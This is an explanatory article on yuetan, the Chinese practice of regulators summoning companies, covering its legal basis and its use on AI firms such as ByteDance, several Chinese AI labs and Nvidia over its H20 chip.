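# Yuetan: how Chinese regulators summon AI companies to explain and correct their conduct

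## What is a yuetan, and what legal force does it have?

A yuetan (约谈) is a meeting to which a Chinese regulator summons a company's representatives, usually senior managers, to explain a problem and correct it. Officials tell the company what they object to and what they expect it to change. The meeting is not itself a penalty, but a fine or suspension may follow if nothing changes.

Yuetan has no settled English translation. A vocabulary lesson in the state-run China Daily, *两部门有关负责人约谈腾讯、网易等游戏企业和平台* (2021), translates it as "summon someone for a talk". An English text in China Daily (2016) uses "Admonishing Interview", and lawyers also write "administrative interview" and "regulatory conversation". The choice affects how readers understand the event, because a summons, unlike an interview, sounds like an order to appear.

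Many Chinese agencies hold such meetings, but two matter most for AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator. It has national and local offices and a parent body inside the Communist Party, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. WilmerHale's client note *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023) traces how the agency started out policing online content and how successive statutes added data security, personal information, cross-border data transfers and security reviews of network products. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition, pricing, advertising and consumer protection, and provinces and cities have their own market regulators.

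Unlike a police summons, or chuanhuan (传唤), a yuetan gives officials no power to hold or restrain anyone. News reports that a regulator "summoned" a company can make the two easy to confuse. Police serve a chuanhuan on someone they suspect of an offence. *China*, an Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada research note on Chinese summonses, sets out the rules as of 2023. Questioning in a criminal case may last up to twelve hours, or twenty-four if the case is especially serious and complex and calls for detention. In administrative cases that police handle, the limit is eight hours, which can also be extended to twenty-four. Police may use handcuffs and rope on a suspect in a public-security or immigration case who has no legitimate reason for refusing to come. They can also serve a chuanhuan on company executives who were directly responsible for their organisation's breach of public-security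 rules.

### How a yuetan proceeds

On 2 September 2021 the Ministry of Transport called in 11 ride-hailing companies, including Didi Chuxing. Officials from other agencies, including SAMR and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, also took part. They objected to platforms recruiting drivers and cars without the required licences. They told the companies to stop, to inspect their own operations, and to adopt safety measures for drivers and passengers. Regulators published a notice the same day. *Buzz Words* (2021), a bilingual item about the meeting on 21英语网, a site for Chinese learners of English, shows how hard it is to determine the force of such a meeting. In the English version, the ministries "ordered" the companies to stop illegal operations, while the companies "were asked" to inspect themselves. The Chinese version uses one word, 要求, which can mean ask, require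 or demand.

The trigger may also be a security risk that officials have found, an incident such as a data leak, or repeated complaints that the company has not answered. Regulators usually want to meet the legal representative (the person who acts for the company in law), the manager in charge or, at a news site, the editor-in-chief. They then expect the company to promise rectification (整改), which means correcting the problem, usually by a deadline, and reporting back.

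Regulators publish notices of some meetings within hours, while other meetings leave little public record of what happened next. In August 2025, the market regulator of Guizhou province interviewed five online travel platforms and required each to inspect and correct its own conduct. Chun-Kit Ng noted in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that details of what each platform then did are not public.

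After a yuetan, officials may take no further action, call the company in again, issue a formal order, or open an investigation that ends in a penalty. Any such step is separate from the yuetan, even when the two happen close together. When the Zhengzhou city market regulator interviewed the travel platform Ctrip in September 2025, it also issued a formal rectification order, dated 4 September, which was a legal document separate from the interview.

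Communist Party officials can also take part in a yuetan. Six days after the ride-hailing meeting, the Party's Publicity Department and the National Press and Publication Administration led one with Tencent, NetEase and other games companies, according to China Daily. A Party department is not an administrative agency, so its part in a yuetan is even harder to challenge in an administrative court.

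### From tax offices to internet news

Tax offices held interviews of this kind with taxpayers before the internet regulators wrote rules for theirs. The interviews were useful because an official could raise a doubt about a taxpayer's affairs, hear an explanation and give a warning before a dispute arose. In *论税务约谈机制的制度缺失及完善建议*, an article on the gaps in the tax interview system, Liao Shimei (廖仕梅, 2024) classes the tax interview as a non-compulsory act meant to prevent disputes. Liao distinguishes it from mediation and settlement, which resolve existing disputes, and from the formal questioning of a taxpayer.

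Liao also finds that the tax interview has a thin legal basis, gives officials no way to discipline taxpayers who have acted fraudulently, and does too little to protect taxpayers' rights. Fixing the last two problems would require both more power for officials and more safeguards for taxpayers, but both problems exist because few rules govern the interview. The yuetan had the same difficulty when it spread to other fields.

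One of those fields is official statistics. The Beijing statistics bureau's (北京市统计局) rules for yuetan over faked data define the meeting as an "administrative measure" (行政措施). The bureau tells the people it summons what the violation is and what they must correct. It may meet them individually, or as a group if the cause is the same and the corrections are similar. Those summoned include people from the city's own districts and departments, so one government body can use the yuetan to discipline another.

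The CAC wrote the practice into rules for the internet in 2015. It issued its ten-article provisions on interviews with internet news services (互联网新闻信息服务单位约谈工作规定) on 28 April, and they took effect on 1 June. According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (2015), they apply when a news service seriously violates a law or regulation. Officials then meet the person in charge to give a warning, point out problems or order the service to correct them.

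Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* (2015), a digest of a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists some of the grounds on which a news service could be called in: failing to handle citizens' complaints promptly; making illegitimate gains by publishing, reprinting or deleting news; acting too slowly against illegal information; and delaying the supervisory measures that regulators required. The record of the interview went into the service's annual inspection file. A service that did not make the corrections risked heavy fines, closure or the loss of its licence.

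Under the 2015 rules, a yuetan is therefore a conversation in which officials may give an order, and a company that ignores the order risks losing its licence. That risk probably mattered more to companies than the fine. A list of powers from the internet information office of Yinchuan (银川市互联网信息办公室), a city in north-western China, reproduces the penalties in the separate 2017 rules on internet news. A service that publishes banned content receives a formal warning and a deadline for correction. If the case is serious or the service refuses to correct it, the office suspends its news updates and fines it 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, roughly $3,000 to $4,000. The fine would be trivial for a large platform, but the suspension would prevent a news service from doing its main business.

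From 2017 the yuetan was also part of the CAC's general procedure for imposing penalties. Article 35 of the *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017), published in translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, allowed officials to interview an internet information service provider before deciding on a penalty. They then had to write up a transcript. A 2022 draft of new rules, which DigiChina translated as *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), extended the interview from service providers to any "party", in keeping with the CAC's larger remit. The final version, in force since June 2023, keeps the interview in Article 38.

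### The power in statute

The main statutory basis for yuetan of online services is the Cybersecurity Law. China enacted it in 2016, and a 14-article amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, as the Library of Congress noted in *China* (2026). The interview power is now Article 58 in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

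That article lets government departments at provincial level or above interview the legal representative or principal person in charge of a "network operator", a broad term that includes companies with online services. They can do so if they find either "relatively significant security risks" in the network or that a security breach or failure has occurred. They do not have to find that the company broke the law. The departments "may" hold the interview, but the operator "shall" take measures as required, carry out rectification and remove the danger.

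A city or county office cannot use Article 58, which gives the power to interview only to offices at provincial level and above. It can still interview a company under the CAC's procedural rules if it is already preparing a penalty, because offices at county level and above have jurisdiction over penalties, according to WilmerHale. Article 58 lets officials act early, on the basis of a risk, while interviews under the procedural rules come late, when investigators have collected their evidence and a decision is near.

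A company that ignores what officials ask for can be fined, though indirectly, because fines under the Cybersecurity Law attach to particular duties. Under Article 61, for example, an operator that neglects certain basic security obligations receives an order to rectify and a warning, and may have to pay 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to rectify, or if harm results, the fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and the managers directly responsible pay up to 100,000 yuan each. The higher fine for refusal applies only when the company refuses an Article 61 order. A request made in an Article 58 interview is not automatically such an order, but officials can issue it as one if the company has neglected a duty that Article 61 covers.

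The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021, also give regulators interview powers in their fields. Ng reports that the 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law expressly authorised interviews in competition cases, and SAMR has since built a graded procedure of letters and notices around them. Rules specific to algorithms and generative AI contain further interview clauses.

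### Guidance, investigation or disguised penalty

A company's rights in responding to a yuetan depend on how Chinese law classifies the meeting. Ng places it at the intersection of administrative guidance and administrative investigation, since it has no direct legal effect but stronger enforcement often follows. A more critical view is that some of these meetings are in effect penalties.

If a yuetan is guidance, it is advice that the company may decline. Officials then owe the company no hearing, since they are deciding nothing, and the company cannot sue. A 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2018) excludes administrative guidance and acts with no external legal effect from the suits against the government that courts will hear. This reasoning is sound as long as the advice is optional, but that is hard to maintain under Article 58, because an operator that "shall"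 carry out rectification has a legal duty. The guidance label suits a friendly warning about a minor matter but fits poorly when a provincial regulator specifies what a company must change after a security incident.

Treating the yuetan as a step in an investigation better fits the CAC's procedural rules, which put the interview just before the penalty decision and require a transcript. On this view, a company would be unwise to stay away, because Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to cooperate with lawful supervision and inspection, and a regulator could argue that an interview is part of both. Managers would also need to be careful about what they say, since the 2022 draft counted the parties' statements as evidence and let officials use material they had lawfully gathered before formally opening a case. The company gets its chance to respond later, when the penalty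 is proposed. It can sue only over the final decision, because the Supreme People's Court also bars suits over preparatory steps such as research and consultation.

The argument that a yuetan is a disguised penalty starts from its effects. A public notice that names a company can damage its reputation, and the changes that officials demand may cost far more than the fine they could have imposed. A yuetan can also resemble a penalty in form, since a warning is both one of the formal penalties on Yinchuan's list and part of the conversation that the 2015 rules describe. If a court accepted the argument, the officials would have skipped nearly every step that the law requires for a penalty. Under Article 40 of the CAC's current rules, an office may not issue a penalty decision if it failed to notify the company beforehand or refused to hear its case. The company could also ask for an internal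 government review, called administrative reconsideration, or go to court.

That argument is weaker as a legal claim than as a description of what companies experience. A penalty directly takes something away, such as money or permission to operate, and a yuetan does not. Bad publicity does real harm, but through the reactions of customers and investors. The argument is stronger when officials demand something specific, such as withdrawing a feature by a set date, and make clear what will happen if the company does not comply. A company in that position might do better to ask officials to put the demand in a formal order, which would give a court a written act to examine.

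### How a statutory power can remain informal

Commentators often describe the yuetan as informal or "soft" enforcement, even though several national laws provide for it. Those laws authorize officials to hold the meeting but leave most of its conduct open. Article 58 refers to "prescribed authorities and procedures" but does not itself set a notice period, standard of proof or time limit, or require a written decision. The CAC's procedural rules add little beyond the transcript.

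The same rules treat penalties very differently. At least two qualified officers must collect the evidence. The office must tell the company the proposed penalty and its factual and legal basis. If the proposed penalty is a large fine, the loss of a licence or an order to cease operating, the company has five working days to request a hearing. Qualified lawyers must approve the decision in cases that are difficult or affect major public interests. The office must decide within 90 days of opening the case, with 60 more if the case is complex. The 2022 draft also required the written decision to tell the company how to seek reconsideration or sue, and barred officials from increasing a penalty because the company had defended itself.

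Because a yuetan requires so little procedure, officials can hold one quickly and on evidence that might not support a fine. The draft told officials not to punish a minor violation that a company had promptly corrected and that had caused no harm, so a company that fixes the problem promptly after the meeting may keep its record clean. But if the case ends without a penalty decision, the company has nothing to appeal, even if it believes the regulator was wrong.

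## How have Chinese regulators used it on algorithm and generative AI providers?

Regulators can summon most companies that offer the public an algorithm or a chatbot under general laws that give officials interview powers, so they do not need an AI-specific rule. In 2026, officials held yuetan over New Year promotions, missing labels on AI-generated content and, according to press reports, user data that may have reached an American AI company.

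### Which AI rules mention the yuetan

China has separate rules for different uses of AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview for companies by the law firm Han Kun, begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Rules on deep synthesis, meaning software that generates or alters voices, images and virtual people, followed in January 2023. The measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, the AI content labelling rules in September 2025, and the measures on AI that offers human-like companionship in July 2026.

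The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms do not mention yuetan. Under Article 28, officials assess and inspect services, tell the provider what to correct and set a deadline. They can therefore demand the same corrections as in a yuetan without summoning a senior manager. Article 31 sets penalties for breaches that no higher law punishes. Officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000.

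The draft of those provisions put the CAC alone in charge. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) point out in *Translation*, their English version of the rules, that the final text added other agencies, including the police and SAMR. An algorithm provider may therefore hear from several regulators, each with interview powers in its own field.

Officials can apply the general laws to deepfake apps and chatbots. The deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures both cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their legal basis in their first article. The AI rules add duties that officials can accuse a company of neglecting. Under the labelling rules, for example, a provider must use text, sound or graphics to tell users that content is AI-generated, and must write its name or code into the file's metadata.

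The measures on human-like AI have their own interview clause, Article 29. The CAC and four other departments issued the measures on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and keep up an emotional exchange with the user, such as virtual companions. They do not cover customer-service bots or work assistants that involve no such exchange. Article 29 (translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026) closely follows Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law on when officials may summon a provider, whom they may call in and what the provider must then do.

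The CAC's draft of December 2025 reserved this power for offices at provincial level and above. The final text drops that limit and lists the departments that hold the power: the CAC and its local offices, and the departments for development and reform, industry and information technology, and public security. A city office might conclude that it can now summon the maker of a companion app on its own. That reading could be challenged, because Article 29 still requires officials to act within their prescribed powers, and the provincial limit in the Cybersecurity Law remains. Because the list includes public security, the police can also hold a yuetan with such a company, so a manager they contact would need to ask whether they are holding a yuetan or serving a chuanhuan.

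The drafters also toughened the penalties in the final version. The harshest sanction the draft itself created was suspension of the service. Article 30 of the final version lets officials add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses an order to correct or the case is serious. If users' lives or health have been harmed, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. As under the Cybersecurity Law, the fine for refusal applies only to formal orders, not to requests made in a yuetan.

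A yuetan under these measures could also affect a provider's later safety assessments. The provider must submit one to the provincial office when it launches a service, and when it has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider corrected any major safety problem that regulators had notified it of.

### February 2026: New Year promotions

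On 13 February 2026, four days before Chinese New Year, SAMR summoned seven platform operators, including Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Meituan, over their promotions. Officials told them that these promotions must comply strictly with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and other laws, according to CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent enforcement.

Several companies had launched AI "red envelope" promotions before the holiday, named after the cash gifts traditionally given at New Year. CMS first writes that the meeting "may have been related" to these promotions, but later in the same summary treats them as the reason for it. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on, so the case is weak evidence of how SAMR treats AI. Even if the giveaways did prompt the meeting, SAMR was concerned with how the companies competed for customers and did not object to anything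 their AI models had produced.

The demand was general, and CMS mentions no deadline, order or fine. SAMR has fined platforms in other cases. In December 2025 it ordered the shopping service Kuaishou Shop to correct a series of violations and imposed 26.7 million yuan in fines and confiscations. On 17 April 2026 it imposed penalties totalling 3.6 billion yuan, about $500 million, on seven e-commerce platforms for food-safety failures such as not checking shops' licences. It also fined their legal representatives a total of 19.7 million yuan. In both cases SAMR had found specific violations, whereas the February meeting looks like a warning to several companies at once, which SAMR could give before the holiday without first proving a case against any of them.

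### April 2026: missing labels at ByteDance

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that inspections had found AI-generated content without effective labels on three products of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The products were Jianying, a video editor called CapCut in English; Maoxiang, or Catbox, which lets users create virtual characters and talk to them; and Jimeng, or Dreamina, which generates images and video. The CAC said they had violated the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling rules (Jiang 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

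The CAC had its local offices summon the operators, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). The offices also ordered corrections, issued warnings and took action against the staff responsible. None of the English-language reports names those staff, gives a deadline for the corrections, or describes what happened to the staff or what ByteDance changed afterwards.

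English readers could easily misjudge what the local offices did, because each outlet translated "yuetan" differently. Jiang wrote that the operators "were summoned", while TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, referred to "regulatory interviews". Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) uses "regulatory inquiries" and lists them with the orders and warnings as "measures or penalties". The word "punished" in the headline is accurate only because the offices also issued formal warnings.

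The local offices probably did not rely on Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, because a missing label breaches a duty but is hard to describe as a security risk or incident. The CAC's procedural rules fit the facts better. If the offices used those rules, the yuetan was a step towards the warning, not a milder alternative to it.

Labels matter to the CAC partly because there are too many AI-generated clips for regulators to check one by one. Xinhua reported that China had 602 million generative AI users and that more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips were made in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before. A provider such as Jimeng can label each clip as it makes it, while a platform that receives the clip later has to work out where it came from. Article 9 of the 2022 provisions had already required platforms to label any unlabelled AI-generated content they found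 before passing it on.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

Two days after the ByteDance announcement, the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the launch to 30 April and the results of the first phase to 6 July. The inspections covered AI platforms, apps, agents and providers of large models. The entry's summary of the results lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu (the company behind MiniMax) and DeepSeek among the companies involved. Companies named in the results did not necessarily have to attend a yuetan.

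By 2 September, officials across China had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). They were looking for false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content harmful to minors. The figures for accounts, websites and apps combine measures of different severity, so some accounts may not have been banned and some websites and apps may have stayed online.

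Xinhua gives no number for yuetan, but it would be small beside these totals. If the count of removals began with the campaign, officials and platforms took down about 45,000 items a day, too many to handle by calling in managers. A takedown or ban deals with a single post or user, while in a yuetan officials can ask the company to change the system that let the post through, such as its filters, labelling software or checks on new accounts.

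Officials also asked for such changes without summoning anyone. Beijing told platforms to upgrade their content review to catch new variants of banned material, while Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves. The CAC reported that Douyin, Weibo and other platforms had expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, and that chatbot services including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output. It also said that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had begun to recheck apps they already carried. Through the app stores, the CAC can reach thousands of small developers whom it would never summon individually. All of these reported improvements come from the regulator's own account of its campaign, and Xinhua offers no independent measure of them.

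Group briefings are easy to mistake for yuetan. In May 2026 Shanghai's internet regulator met with 17 platforms, including AI services, shopping sites, app stores and open-source communities. MLex's *Shanghai tightens oversight of AI platforms in national crackdown* (2026) calls this a special enforcement meeting. Officials urged the platforms to review and correct themselves, improve technical safeguards and set up lasting compliance systems. RedNote, MiniMax and Pinduoduo said they had upgraded their safety systems and started internal campaigns.

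According to MLex, officials did not accuse any of the 17 companies of a particular violation, which is the best reason to leave the meeting out of a count of yuetan. The number of companies is not a reason to exclude it, since regulators can hold a yuetan with a group, as the Ministry of Transport did with 11 ride-hailing firms in 2021. SAMR's February meeting is a borderline case. SAMR summoned the seven companies over promotions they were running, which makes it a yuetan, but the instruction to obey the law could have been given at a briefing. Any count of yuetan on AI companies will therefore depend on whether it includes such meetings.

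### September 2026: seven AI labs and Anthropic's report

The most serious reported case began on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a report on the misuse of its systems. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of relaying their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. The seven were Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

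On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The story relies on unnamed "people with knowledge of the matter". Jing Yang, one of its two reporters, wrote on X that the CAC had summoned all seven companies, then quickly focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) found that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

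The choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that the CAC was worried more about exposed data than about distillation. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges with Claude in total. According to Stan, Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for just over 12 million, all within 14 days in July. If the CAC had objected mainly to distillation, Alibaba would have been the obvious target. But some of the requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed on came from real users who did not know where their questions were going, and the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that these included information about military facilities. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, summarised the official concern as a fear that sensitive military, police and business data had become visible to the Americans, in breach of China's data security rules.

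The CAC thus took an American company's evidence about Chinese labs seriously while Chinese diplomats were rejecting similar charges. On 8 September, US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies had accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington not to make false accusations, according to Sputnik. The two positions are compatible, since a government can deny that its companies copied American models and still want to know whether those companies leaked Chinese data.

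Sputnik, citing Western media reports based on unnamed sources, wrote that the CAC then sent staff to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives and employees and judge how serious the leak was. Sputnik's Chinese text also calls this 约谈, though it went beyond an ordinary yuetan. Article 58 does not extend to ordinary employees, so officials would more plausibly rely on their powers of inspection and investigation to question them on the premises. If the reports are right, the CAC used the first round of meetings to find out which companies deserved a closer look, then gathered facts at those two.

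The case may have changed conduct at companies the CAC was not investigating. Other Chinese AI firms began their own audits, according to *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026). The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot was still open on 22 September, and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. No outcome appears to have become public since.

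## What happened after Nvidia was summoned over its H20 chip?

In the best-known yuetan of an AI company, the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible security risks in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits. The CAC does not appear to have published a finding since, but Nvidia sold very few H20s in China afterwards.

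### From the April restrictions to the summons

Nvidia had sold the H20 in China since late 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip there, which in effect stopped sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In mid-July the Trump administration reversed the decision, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced this in Beijing. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. Washington had promised the licences but did not grant them until August, so Nvidia could not yet ship the chip when the CAC summoned it.

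Meanwhile, American politicians wanted to know where exported chips ended up, because smugglers were getting banned models into China. In May, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to make chipmakers build location checks into export-controlled chips, according to Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. The bill also left room for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The White House endorsed the idea of location checks in its AI Action Plan in July, but the bill had not advanced by August.

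### What the CAC alleged and demanded

The CAC announced the meeting the same day. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the full notice into English. The notice begins by claiming that Nvidia's computing chips have recently "been exposed for having serious security issues". Xinhua's English report, carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), uses the weaker word "alleged". The CAC did not say who had found these issues or what they were.

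It then gave two reasons for concern: US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. Neither reason is specific to the H20. The lawmakers' proposal was for future chips, not those already on sale, and Nvidia could have mature tracking and shutdown technologies without having put them in the H20.

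The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but no particular articles. Each law has an interview clause, but not all of these clauses clearly cover a chip supplier. The Cybersecurity Law's clause applies to network operators, and the Personal Information Protection Law's applies to organisations that process personal data. Nvidia's customers clearly fit both descriptions, but Nvidia may fit neither when its chip is in someone else's data centre. Article 44 of the Data Security Law is a better basis, since it lets officials summon any "relevant organizations or individuals" when they find a significant risk in data processing.

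The CAC required Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting documents. It is unclear from this wording whether officials believed the chip had a backdoor or only feared that it might. Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported the stronger claim that the CAC had asserted a backdoor vulnerability in the H20. The CAC did not announce a deadline, accuse Nvidia of a violation or order rectification.

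### Location checks, off switches and backdoors

The notice conflates three things that work differently. A location check estimates where a chip is. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check does not let anyone read the customer's data or stop the chip.

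A remote off switch needs a way to send the chip a command, and hardware or software that carries it out. Alternatively, engineers can design a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission to continue. They can also combine an off switch with a location check. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US proposal for on-chip location verification and "boot restrictions", under which a chip in the wrong country would presumably not start.

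*Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, defines a backdoor as a hidden way around a system's normal authentication or security controls. By that definition, a location check that Nvidia disclosed and the customer controlled would not be a backdoor, but a secret off switch would be. So would a hidden route to the customer's data, even if nobody could use it to find or disable the chip.

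There appears to be no public technical evidence of any of these in the H20, such as a test result, a suspect component or code. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, alleged that Nvidia chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor. Chinese experts were more careful. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a repost of a China Daily article, the head of a telecoms industry association called tracking functions technically viable, and an adviser to the industry ministry discussed what would follow "if" the chips really had backdoor risks.

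American officials' statements are mixed evidence on whether Nvidia's chips could already be tracked. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended using "new and existing location verification features", which suggests that some chips could already support such checks. But Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that on 5 August a senior official was still describing discussions about what "software or physical changes" might improve tracking. Those discussions would have been less necessary if Nvidia's chips already had everything the CAC feared.

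### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., explained why in an August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure, because a hacker who learned to use it could disable the same chips the government could. He cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

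Reber also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the customer runs, such as diagnostics and performance monitoring, so the denial does not rule out a location check in software that a customer chooses to install. The denial was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, since American lawmakers might require Nvidia to build hardware controls.

These are good reasons for Nvidia not to want a backdoor, and the company would lose customers everywhere if someone found one. But Reber offered no independent test of the H20. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs", which would be hard for any chipmaker to supply because design documents can't show that nobody added a hidden function.

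### The collapse of H20 sales

Beijing does not appear to have announced a ban on the H20. Most of what is known about its advice to buyers comes from unnamed sources. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the chip. The authorities advised most strongly against using it for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The Financial Times carried a similar story, according to Fortune (2025).

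Companies' later announcements are consistent with those reports. Tencent said it had enough AI chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to a summary of the Chinese trade press in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). Nvidia's late-August forecast to investors assumed no H20 sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licences. Earlier in the year, it had estimated that US export controls would cost it $8 billion in a single quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

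It is hard to tell how much of this the yuetan caused, because the notices to buyers went out at about the same time and contained a more direct request. Chen (2025) did not at first treat the summons as a ban. *For Nvidia*, an analysis originally prepared for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, predicted that H20 sales would remain strong at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and noted that Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC. The forecast proved wrong within weeks, and the reported advice to buyers explains this better than anything in the CAC's notice.

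### Later chips

In December 2025 President Trump cleared the sale to China of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. DW (2026), citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. DW also cited a report in The Information that Beijing had told some companies it would approve purchases only in special cases, such as research with universities.

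On 24 February 2026 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump in May. By then Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but DIGITIMES Asia's *US clears Nvidia’s H200 for China, but Beijing can still say no* (2026) reported that no deliveries had followed.

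Beijing relaxed its position in the summer. In early July, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering approving 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. A week later, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that a "trivial" number had shipped, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received some H200s under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Washington had reportedly licensed each company to buy up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

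Nvidia's AI chip sales to China grew for one quarter and then stopped. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s. These sales made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from sales of data centre processors in China.

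Both governments had made the business harder. China had been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The day before Kress spoke, Washington had issued rules to keep advanced US chips out of foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. The 2025 yuetan concerned a different chip, the H20, so the end of H200 sales should not be read as a late result of it.

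### How the case differs from an ordinary yuetan

In the ByteDance case, officials named the violations and ordered corrections. With Nvidia, the CAC questioned whether the chip was safe and left the company to show that it was. The CAC identified no specific fault, so Nvidia had nothing definite to correct.

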